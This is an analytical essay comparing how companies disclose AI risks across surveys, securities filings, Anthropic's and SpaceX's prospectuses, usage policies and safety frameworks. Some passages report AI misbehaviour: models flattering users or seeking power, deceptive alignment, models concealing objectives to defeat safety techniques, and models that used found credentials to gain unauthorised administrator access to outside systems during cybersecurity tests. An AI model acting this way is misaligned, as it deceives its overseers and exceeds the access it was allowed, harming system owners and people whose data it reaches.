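They surveyed 200 companies and 539 documents to see whether companies acknowledge the risks that experts consider most important. They did not ask whether risk lists follow business models, but their results are relevant to two of the three forms of that claim. The expert ratings come from a companion study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts rated the same risks over three rounds. The experts estimated how likely each risk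 was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards. More than a million deaths, for example, counted as catastrophic. The experts also rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, and how responsible each type of company was for dealing with it.

| Risk | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | 100 largest companies acknowledging it | 13 general-purpose AI developers among them acknowledging it |
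|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | 31% |
| Competitive dynamics | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| False information | 52% | 16% | 46% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 62% |
| Power centralization | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 69% |
| Environmental harm | 40% | 16% | 54% |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 85% |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2% | 15% |
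| Devaluation of human creativity | 37% | 25% | 69% |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% | 46% |

Dangerous capabilities are an AI system's abilities that could enable mass harm, such as deceiving people or spreading copies of itself. Competitive dynamics are races in which developers or states deploy AI at the expense of safety. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluation of human creativity.

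### Danger to the public explains little

Saeri and colleagues tested whether companies write most about the most serious dangers by comparing the first two columns of numbers. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one reverses the other. The result was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. It was −0.26 when they used the experts' estimates for a world with practical, affordable safeguards.

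These figures make a strong link between danger and acknowledgement unlikely, but the interval is still consistent with a weak one. The calculation uses only 23 risks because the data on AI welfare were poor. The experts' estimates also range only from 29% for toxic content to 54% for dangerous capabilities, so the severity ranking depends on fairly small differences.

The weak link mainly weakens one innocent explanation for companies' lists, that they simply follow the size of the danger. It doesn't show that companies are being selfish, since a food company can sensibly write more about hackers than about AI systems that copy themselves.

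### Risks to the company

The probability that a company acknowledged a risk rose by 7.4 percentage points for each point of its sector's rated vulnerability to that risk (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.8). This is consistent with companies being more likely to list risks they are more exposed to, but companies in sectors rated extremely vulnerable to a risk still left it out 77% of the time.

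However, the vulnerability scale largely separates information and finance companies from everyone else, which weakens the result. Experts gave the information sector (including software, telecoms and web companies) a high score on every risk, and manufacturing a middling score on almost all of them. Information companies in the top 100 acknowledged 7.1 risks on average, more than twice as many as any other sector, perhaps simply because they know more about AI. Saeri and colleagues describe no adjustment for how much a company says about AI risk in general.

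Comparing two risks within the same group of companies reduces this problem. Of the 21 finance and insurance companies in the top 100, 11 acknowledged fraud and 10 acknowledged discrimination. Among the other 79 companies, 18 acknowledged fraud and 31 acknowledged discrimination. Financial companies put unusual weight on fraud, even allowing for how much they say overall. Fraud costs them money, so this emphasis seems to match their exposure. But they also employ many fraud specialists, and some companies, such as Visa and Mastercard, sell fraud prevention.

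The passages that Saeri and colleagues quote also show that risk categories that sound like harm to people can include risks to the company itself. Under "devaluation of human creativity," the Japanese trading house Itochu describes the harm to voice actors, but Disney worries about protecting its own intellectual property, Apple about the use of copyrighted material in training, and Qualcomm about losing rights to products developed with AI. Under loss of privacy, the investment firm Blackstone warns that confidential information typed into an AI tool could reach its competitors.

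A single code can also cover both a danger to the company and a danger from it. PepsiCo and T-Mobile fear that criminals will use AI to attack them, while Google and Microsoft discuss the possibility that AI models will help attackers. All four count as acknowledging weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues chose these passages as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 35 companies in that row were mainly concerned about danger to themselves.

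The choice of documents probably also strengthens the match between the AI risks companies list and those their businesses are exposed to, because 223 of the 539 documents were annual reports, which focus on risks to the business.

### Risks from the company

None of the 13 general-purpose developers acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics as risks. Experts rated such developers' responsibility for addressing these two risks at 4.2 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. The omissions are consistent with developers protecting themselves, since their revenue may depend on controlling powerful models and releasing them before their rivals do.

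Only one of the 200 companies, the Dutch publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer, acknowledged competitive dynamics. It wrote in an e-book that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. Acknowledging a risk in other companies' products does a company little harm and may even help it sell its own.

Companies that supply chips, cloud computing or data for AI were more likely than others to acknowledge environmental harm, although the omission claim predicts that they will avoid the subject. Of the 25 such companies in the top 100, 10 acknowledged it, compared with 6 of the other 75. These suppliers acknowledged about twice as many risks overall as the other companies, but were five times as likely to acknowledge this one. Pressure from investors and from climate reporting rules may have made the subject difficult to leave out.

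Job losses are another awkward subject for companies that sell automation. Only three of the top 100 companies acknowledged inequality and unemployment as risks. One was IBM, an AI model developer, which warns that widespread use of AI agents could displace workers. The other 12 developers did not, but a sample of 13 is too small to show whether they left these risks out to protect sales.

The evidence on overreliance is more suggestive. Six companies in the top 100 acknowledged this risk, and Saeri and colleagues quote five of them: Microsoft, SAP, Salesforce, Palantir and L'Oréal. Their breakdown by sector shows that the sixth is in the information sector. So at most one of Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Tencent, which all run very large consumer services, acknowledged the risk in the documents surveyed. The first four companies quoted sell software largely to organisations,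 which have reason to want staff to check an AI system's answers. Companies that run consumer services gain from longer use, so they have less reason to mention overreliance. We would see this pattern if companies left out risks to protect themselves, but it rests on very few companies.

Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards and other documents about individual models, where a developer might well discuss overreliance or misalignment. They found that only 15% of general-purpose developers acknowledged misalignment, but some of the other 85% may discuss it in the excluded documents. The finding also doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were outside the sample.

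Eleven of the 13 developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two, Google and IBM, acknowledged misalignment. Experts considered the two risks almost equally likely to cause severe harm, and assigned developers slightly more responsibility for misalignment than for discrimination. Discrimination's long history in law and public debate may explain the gap better than any difference in products.

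Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a company's responsibility for a risk and whether it acknowledged that risk. For companies that deploy AI, experts gave the highest responsibility score to multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, but only 1 of 96 deployers acknowledged them. Responsibility does seem to matter for a few risks. General-purpose developers, which have the most responsibility for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, said little about either risk, but they were the only companies in the top 100 to acknowledge them. Two acknowledged misalignment and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities.

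### The missing product data

The survey can't test remedy matches, because Saeri and colleagues didn't record what each company sells. They did record mitigations, which are actions a company says it takes to reduce AI risk. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described at least one mitigation and 68 acknowledged at least one risk, so at least three described mitigations without acknowledging any risk.

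Companies rarely said which risk a mitigation addressed, and coders often disagreed about how to classify mitigations. Better mitigation data still wouldn't show what a company sells, since a mitigation can be as internal as training staff to use AI safely. But Saeri and colleagues have published their data and code, so another team could add a table of products. The 200 companies include Cisco and Fortinet, which both sell security products. Fortinet's annual report mentions job displacement and hallucination (the generation of false statements), so at least one security vendor lists a risk that security software doesn't reduce.

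Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. The bank isn't one of the 200 companies surveyed, but some of those companies fund the wider research group. The results don't obviously favour banks, since financial companies in the top 100 acknowledged 2.9 risks on average, the same as the top 100 as a whole.

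### One company, three kinds of report

A company's apparent priorities can depend on which of its reports one reads. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, published in November 2025 by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the Partnership on AI, covers more than 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others. It separates financial reports, sustainability reports and documents specifically about AI. Google says it helped set up the Partnership, which is a non-profit.

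| Topic | Any report | Financial reports | Sustainability reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking laws or regulations | 84% | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity breaches, data loss and IT failure | 80% | 78% | 10% | 10% |
| Bias and fairness | 64% | 36% | 22% | 44% |
| Effects on the workforce | 32% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| Environmental harm from AI | 30% | 12% | 24% | 8% |

The financial reports show a strong exposure match, with legal trouble and security breaches far ahead of every other risk. The AI reports contain much more about fairness, nothing about legal liability, and little about environmental harm, which companies mostly discuss in their sustainability reports. Companies aren't necessarily being evasive, because each kind of report has its own purpose, but researchers who relied on AI reports alone would mistake much of this division for omission.

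Technology companies were more likely than others to cover environmental harm (48% against 12%) and effects on the workforce (44% against 20%). This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies simply hid the harms that their own products cause. Still, more than half of technology companies left out each subject. The two surveys also probably share many companies, since both favour very large ones, so their agreement on environmental harm is weaker support than agreement between two separate samples would be.

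The surveys differ sharply on how often companies discuss AI's effects on work. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that 32% of companies discussed effects on the workforce, whereas only 3% of the top 100 in the other survey acknowledged inequality and unemployment. Different samples and different definitions may each explain some of the gap. Allison-Hope and colleagues included positive as well as negative effects and counted borderline cases, so a company could qualify by saying that AI would make jobs better. A test of whether companies omit the risk to workers should count a purely positive statement as an omission.

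The researchers describe their results as directional and say they may have missed some disclosures. They also withheld the companies' names, so others can't match the reports with what each company sells.

### Companies compared with governments and charities

Neither survey includes organisations with nothing to sell. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares companies with governments and non-governmental organisations over an earlier period. It examines 112 documents from 25 countries, written between 2016 and mid-2019, and records which of 25 ethical topics each one covered and in what depth. Documents from governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than those from companies and engaged more with law and regulation.

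The second difference, that companies say less about regulation, could reflect commercial interest, because a company that wants to avoid new rules has reason to say little about them. It could also reflect the ordinary division of labour, because governments make laws and many charities campaign to change them. The narrower range of topics is also hard to interpret, because a count of topics doesn't show why a company left one out.

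The comparison still helps answer one objection to the business-model claim, that every organisation writes about what it does. That tendency alone would not obviously explain why companies cover fewer topics than charities, many of which have a single cause. But the documents predate ChatGPT and the present market for AI models, and companies may have widened their lists since.

### Close readings of the chatbot developers

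De and colleagues cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the first 25 relevant results from each. The 75 documents, collected by July 2025, consist of 38 updates on matters such as policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

These documents discuss misalignment and catastrophe much more openly than one might expect from the survey of listed companies. Anthropic describes models that flatter users or express a desire for power. Google discusses deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises that its goals conflict with its instructions and works around the safeguards. Developers therefore do discuss some of the dangers that their own products might create.

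The companies' statements about regulation fit better with the idea that they emphasize risks to their own business. Anthropic asks for rules that are "as surgical as possible". Google warns that the wrong liability rules "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Google may be right, but it is also presenting a threat to its own legal position as a threat to the public.

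OpenAI's charter contains something like a remedy match, since its answer to the dangers of advanced AI is for OpenAI to build it. The charter says the company must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with the technology's effects on society, because advocating for safety would not be enough. However, OpenAI published the charter in 2018, about two years before it began selling access to its models, so its founders' beliefs explain the passage at least as well as a sales motive does.

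A Google document that De and colleagues quote is a partial exception to the companies' silence on power. In it, Google says it would be "undemocratic" for companies alone to set standards for some contentious uses of AI. Google concedes that companies shouldn't make certain decisions by themselves, though it doesn't quite acknowledge power centralization.

De and colleagues don't report how many documents mention each risk, and their search words would find pages about safety more readily than pages about, say, employment. They also left out Microsoft, with its documents for business customers. This made sense for a study of what chatbot users might read, but it removed a useful comparison between selling to businesses and selling to the public.

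In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) tried to compare companies' statements with their practice. They examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and technical reports from all but xAI. On their websites, Google discussed responsible AI broadly, while OpenAI concentrated on safety. None of the four companies said on its website who in the company was accountable for responsible AI.

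The researchers counted 391 uses of words associated with responsible AI among 97,854 words in the three technical reports. They give the share as 0.004%, and George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) repeats that figure, but the correct share is 0.4%. Without a count from comparable reports, it is hard to say whether 0.4% is low.

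The choice of words matters more than the total. "Safety" and its variants account for 184 of the 391 uses, while "human rights", "sustainable" and "public interest" never appear. DeepSeek's report uses "safety" once and "open" 34 times. This contrast fits DeepSeek's business model, since it releases open-weight models, but a word count can't show whether "open" describes a software licence or an ethical commitment.

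To examine companies' practices, Aaronson and Moreno asked each company's chatbot how its developer had trained it to respect user rights, fairness and democratic values. The answers are weak evidence because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its training whether or not it is true. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that some readers will object for this reason, but argue that the answers still reflect the developers' priorities. Even if they do, they are closer to another company statement than to a record of what the company did.

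Their best evidence of a gap between words and conduct comes from news reports about privacy. All four chatbots said that their developers had trained them to protect privacy, yet private conversations with xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots had appeared in search results. This differs from omitting a risk, because the companies acknowledged it and the harm happened anyway.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that companies concentrate on the parts of responsible AI that the law requires. Privacy fits that explanation, but they didn't code legal duties, and openness and diversity, which they also found companies stressing, fit it less well. In a later paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), they offer explanations that don't depend on self-interest: developers don't fully understand how their systems reach decisions, responsibility is spread across executives and designers,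 and each conversation with a chatbot is different. A company facing those problems might make vague promises about a risk even if it had no commercial reason to play it down.

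## What companies tell investors

Investors who lose money can compare what a company told them in a securities filing with what it knew, so filings are a useful check on the company's other documents. But the threat of lawsuits also leads companies to list so many risks that finding one in a filing is weak evidence that the company worries about it.

### Why filings list so many risks

Public companies in the United States describe their risk factors each year in a report called a 10-K. A company selling shares to the public for the first time describes them in its prospectus, part of a registration statement called the S-1. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that false or incomplete filings can lead to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or criminal charges. The SEC brought 583 enforcement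 actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year, with $8.2 billion in financial remedies. It has fined several companies for false or misleading claims about their AI, and shareholders have sued others for saying too little about AI's risks.

The rules are stricter for a first sale of shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who lose money because of a misleading registration statement generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. But an extra paragraph about an unlikely risk does the company almost no harm. Lawyers' habits also affect the wording. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published before Anthropic's prospectus, named the law firms working on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings and raised the question of how they would phrase a warning about the end of civilisation.

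Admissions that something has already gone wrong are more informative than the rest of the list. A company can mislead investors by describing a harm as only possible after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a suit accusing Facebook of doing this in its statements about the misuse of user data. When a company says a harm has occurred, its lawyers have probably decided that saying it "may" occur would be legally risky.

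The duty to disclose risks is meant to protect investors. If a chatbot made its users lonelier but they kept paying for it, the company might have no duty to tell shareholders, at least until regulators or courts took an interest. Leaving a harm out of a filing is therefore suspicious mainly when that harm could also cost the company money.

### AI in American annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They checked 385 of the matches by hand and found only two that weren't about AI.

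| Reporting year | Companies mentioning AI anywhere in the filing | Average number of AI sentences in filings that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 19% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 35% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 51% | 9.3 |

Mentions of AI grew fastest in the risk factors. The share of companies mentioning AI there rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, about seven times the share in 2022. Over the same four years, the share mentioning AI in their business descriptions roughly doubled, from 12% to nearly 25%.

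In the 2024 filings, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Few of these companies are likely to have an AI product to promote or protect, so remedy matches and self-protective omission can't explain much of what they write. They may fear competitors or criminals who use AI, and they may also have copied other companies' filings.

The timing doesn't show which of these explanations is right. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the SEC began warning companies about exaggerated AI claims soon afterwards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity risks after the SEC issued guidance on them. Researchers still disagree about whether the additional text was any better.

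The team read 444 sentences from 50 companies' filings for 2024 to find out which AI risks companies describe. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, though cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems were getting more attention. This finding is based on those 50 companies, not the full 7,000. The ten largest technology companies supplied 42% of the sentences initially selected, or about 21 each. The 20 companies chosen because they had just begun to mention AI, and only as a risk, supplied about five each.

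Many statements were generic or gave little detail about how the company was responding. A sentence that any company could have written is poor evidence of one company's priorities, so a study of emphasis could discard sentences that appear in nearly the same words in many filings.

*Constructing Legitimacy Through AI Disclosure* (Sage, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oregon, compares what 100 companies across 11 sectors wrote about AI in their 10-Ks for 2024 or in the equivalent reports that foreign companies file in the United States. It applies legitimacy theory, the idea that organisations try to show that they meet society's expectations. Companies in technology-intensive and heavily scrutinised sectors wrote more about AI and emphasised its risks more. Those in other sectors gave more emphasis to finance, ethics or opportunities.

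Technology companies wrote more about risk, which seems to count against the claim that companies hide the risks they profit from. But they also face more scrutiny, and because Sage rates scrutiny by sector, the comparison can't separate the effect of public pressure from the effect of what companies sell. Every company had to mention AI to enter the sample, so it can't be used to test for complete silence. With 100 companies spread over 11 sectors, a few unusual filings could also change a sector's result.

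The thesis found that companies based outside the United States more often stressed ethical responsibility and regulatory compliance. Differences in law and custom may explain this better than differences in products, although the foreign companies may also have been in somewhat different businesses.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. Nolan counts about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risk, while Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 of 335. The section's length is weak evidence that Anthropic considers its products unusually dangerous. According to Mills, Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words of risk factors for its own share sale, nearly three-quarters as many as Anthropic. Part of Anthropic's section also covers ordinary financial risks, such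 as having committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing it may not need.

Anthropic's most widely quoted warning is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced systems could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic gives no probability in that sentence and doesn't state whether the company itself shares the concern.

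Anthropic is more direct about nearer dangers. It tells investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them. According to Nolan, Anthropic also says that its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it less able to measure how well they are aligned.

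Anthropic also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These admissions are better evidence of what Anthropic knows than the sentence about extinction, because they describe specific events that an investor or regulator could investigate.

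The prospectus presents even dangers to the public as dangers to the business. Anthropic warns that a serious accident involving any company's advanced AI could damage its own reputation and bring sweeping regulation. In the environmental passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns of "public controversy and regulatory scrutiny" over data centres and of new rules or charges that might follow. A coder could count this passage as acknowledging environmental harm, although the risk Anthropic describes is opposition to that harm.

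Besides concentrated power, the prospectus covers other subjects that one might expect a developer to avoid. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. This comes close to acknowledging competitive dynamics, a risk that none of the general-purpose developers in Saeri and colleagues' survey acknowledged. Mills adds that shareholder pressure could put Anthropic's commercial ambitions in conflict with its safety commitments.

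Anthropic's safety commitments are also among the risks, since the Pentagon dispute followed its refusal to allow certain uses of its models. Nolan includes possible nationalisation among the filing's political risks. Anthropic's governance has its own risk factors. A trust has the general power to elect a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trust is supposed to help Anthropic balance its public purpose with its shareholders' interests, so a shareholder who cares only about returns has reason to see it as a risk.

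### Playing the danger down, or selling it

Mowshowitz bases his complaint that Anthropic plays down the danger partly on the filing's wording. He observes that the filing mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as ruling out Anthropic slowing down on its own. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any wider effort to control the pace of AI development to cover the whole industry.

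Anthropic's other public statements support him on the wording. Amodei, its chief executive, has publicly estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity, but investors reading the prospectus learn only that unnamed people have raised concerns.

Ortutay suggests a nearly opposite reading. She writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by emphasising its care about safety. In a letter in the prospectus, the founders tell investors that they started Anthropic in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". On this reading, the warnings are a kind of remedy match, because the danger gives people a reason to buy from and invest in a careful company.

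However, the extinction warning is weaker in the document written to sell shares than in Amodei's public comments. If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect the opposite. This is only weak evidence against the advertising explanation, because cautious lawyers would probably tone down any dramatic claim, sincere or not.

The law may also explain why the prospectus includes the warning. Amodei's estimate was already public, and Semafor reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, saying that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". If Anthropic had left extinction out of its prospectus, an unhappy shareholder could have quoted Amodei and the researcher in court. Its lawyers would therefore have wanted the warning included whether the company feared extinction, profited from the fear or thought it exaggerated.

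The founders' letter is better evidence for the sales explanation, because securities law doesn't require one. Anthropic chose to present avoiding danger as a reason for its existence. But founders who sincerely believed this would probably write much the same letter, so it can't show whether the motive was sales or conviction.

The share price doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had priced its shares at $83. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares opened the next day at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The warnings didn't prevent a successful sale, but we don't know whether they helped it, because buyers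 also had Anthropic's rapid growth to consider, and many may have treated the risk factors as routine legal text.

### SpaceX and Grok

SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, and listed its shares in June 2026. By Ortutay's count, risk factors take up 38 of the filing's more than 250 pages, and they must cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. The most widely reported AI risks in the filing come from a product already on sale.

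SpaceX lists Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode among its risks. It describes such modes as designed to produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. It also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's technology, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), which drew on a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in April.

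These disclosures are evidence against the idea that companies leave out risks to protect themselves, since SpaceX acknowledges a risk from features it uses to attract users. But several authorities were already investigating, so leaving the subject out would have been legally dangerous. SpaceX also uses mild words, "candid" and "irreverent", for modes it considers risky enough to list.

*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images. American accounting rules call for such a reserve when a company considers a loss probable and can estimate its size. The reserve is therefore firmer evidence of what SpaceX expects than a warning that something might happen, though it also covers other disputes.

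Investors complained about omissions that concerned xAI's value rather than Grok's safety. SOC Investment Group wrote that SpaceX had failed to mention a March post in which Elon Musk said xAI was being "rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. It also argued that SpaceX might need to test whether xAI's assets had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Pressure from investors can make a filing more complete without making it more informative about harm to the public.

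Shareholders in either company have little power to change the risks they read about. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing, says Musk's shares let him elect the majority of the board. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust together have similar control. Investors who dislike the risks can sell their shares, or sue if the company described the risks misleadingly.

The contrast between the two companies partly fits their business models. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and writes about the security and control of its models, while SpaceX offers consumers a chatbot with fewer restraints and writes about the content the chatbot produces. But reporters pick out the most striking passages of a filing, so news coverage may exaggerate the difference. A fair comparison would categorize every risk in both risk sections, except those about rockets and satellites.

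### One company, different readers

OpenAI could soon provide another case. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December, so outsiders can't yet compare its risk factors with what it tells ChatGPT's users.

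Comparing one company's documents, as the ExxonMobil study does, can show whether the company describes a risk differently to people who have different reasons to care about it. But because the business model doesn't vary between those documents, the comparison can't show that it shaped the company's list of risks.

If a company warns investors about a harm to users but never mentions it in anything users are likely to read, it knows about the harm, and it is reasonable to suspect that it left the warning out to protect itself. A researcher could check for this with Grok by comparing the risk factors with what xAI told people when they switched on "Spicy" mode. If a company instead warns the public about a danger but leaves it out of its filing, it may think that shareholders wouldn't lose money, or it may not take its own warning very seriously. Anthropic raises the subject of extinction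 with both audiences, but more cautiously with investors.

A filing also shows what a company knew and when. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that people had circumvented its safeguards and that its models had entered outside systems without permission. If it later told customers that nobody could have foreseen such failures, they could cite that disclosure.

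## Usage policies and frontier safety frameworks

Usage policies set out what customers must do, and frontier safety frameworks set out what the developer must do. This makes them more practical than risk warnings to investors, which a company can issue without promising to act.

### Usage policies in 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* draws on 16 policies from nine AI developers and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers manually reviewed every line, listed 314 risks and sorted them into 45 groups. Thirteen of the company policies were rules for a whole platform, and three were licences for open-weight models. Because some companies had several overlapping policies, the researchers combined the 16 into 13 sets.

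The count of 314 risks makes the policies look more detailed than they were. The researchers produced 132 of the risks by combining lists, pairing each kind of privacy violation with each type of personal data and each discriminatory act with each protected characteristic. They also left out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because those companies' policies were too general to add new categories. That made sense for building a taxonomy, but it weakens the study as evidence about what companies omit, because it excludes the vaguest policies.

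The risks a company covered partly followed the laws where it operated. DeepSeek, the only one of the nine companies to serve all three jurisdictions, covered the most groups of risks. DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies, were the only ones to ban disrupting social order, and each covered more than 90% of the risks in China's rules for generative AI.

But access to more markets doesn't fully explain how many risks a company lists, since Anthropic, OpenAI and the image-generation company Stability AI each served at most two of the three jurisdictions and still covered more than 70% of the 45 risk groups. Government documents in all three jurisdictions mentioned unfair market practices, yet only the two Chinese companies banned them, probably because China's rules were already in force, while the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect and the American executive order was largely voluntary.

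Developers also banned far more than the law required. The AI Act set mandatory requirements for only 7 of the 45 groups. A developer gives up little by banning something that customers might do.

A few entries fit what the companies sold. Only Stability AI explicitly banned non-consensual nudity, and AIR 2024 suggests this was because it was a leading maker of image generators. None of the nine developers banned uses that disempower workers, although the American executive order warned against undue worker surveillance and harmful disruption of the labour force. A developer that sells automation to employers could lose customers by banning such uses, so this gap fits the idea of self-protective omission. But a workable ban would also be hard to write, because ordinary automation can disrupt jobs too.

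Licences for open-weight models are not consistently more or less detailed than the rules for the same developers' own services. A developer might keep a licence short because it can hardly enforce it on people who run a downloaded model themselves, or make it long because the licence is the only control left. Meta's licence for its Llama models was more detailed than the terms for its own AI service, while DeepSeek's licence was much less detailed than its platform rules. Google used much the same language for its services and its open-weight Gemma models, but added defamation to the Gemma rules.

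Only 6 of the 13 sets of policies explicitly covered unsafe autonomous operation, which means putting a model into a system that acts without a person supervising it. More than 10 covered each main type of computer security attack. Governments in all three jurisdictions had mentioned unsafe autonomous operation, so developers had some reason to know about it. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies were weak on it even though China's rules named it, and their terms required users to bear all the risks of using the service.

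In 2024, developers mostly sold chatbots, and inexperience seems a better explanation than self-protection for why some left out unsafe autonomy. Leaving it out today would look self-protective, because developers now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Six of the 13 sets covered the risk, but that doesn't mean fewer than half the companies did, because the sets include two versions of OpenAI's policy and separate licences from companies already counted.

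The clearest change since then is in military use. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute's assessment of nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on such use between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Developers have also begun to describe the most severe risks in separate documents called frontier safety frameworks. AIR 2024 excluded these because they guide a developer's own decisions and don't restrict customers. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

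### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, sets two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches the "High" threshold if, for instance, it can carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

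Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary framework and another that explains how they comply with the law (Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*). The table below describes the voluntary frameworks and notes where a risk appears only in the compliance one. The entries for OpenAI and for Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, come from the companies' own documents. Most of the others come from the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026. "No" means the framework has no separate category for the risk.

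| Company and date of version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation | Reason for leaving a risk out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Legal framework only | Yes | Yes, as sabotage | Legal framework only | Covers only the most extreme risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly as a subject for research | Legal framework only | Tracked risks must meet five criteria |
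| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a lower level of severity | Yes, as exploratory | Leaves none of the five out |
| Meta, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Listed risks must meet four criteria |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Little or none |
| Cohere, February 2025 | Set aside | Yes, as malware and insecure code | Set aside | Set aside | No | Evidence too immature; focus on business customers |

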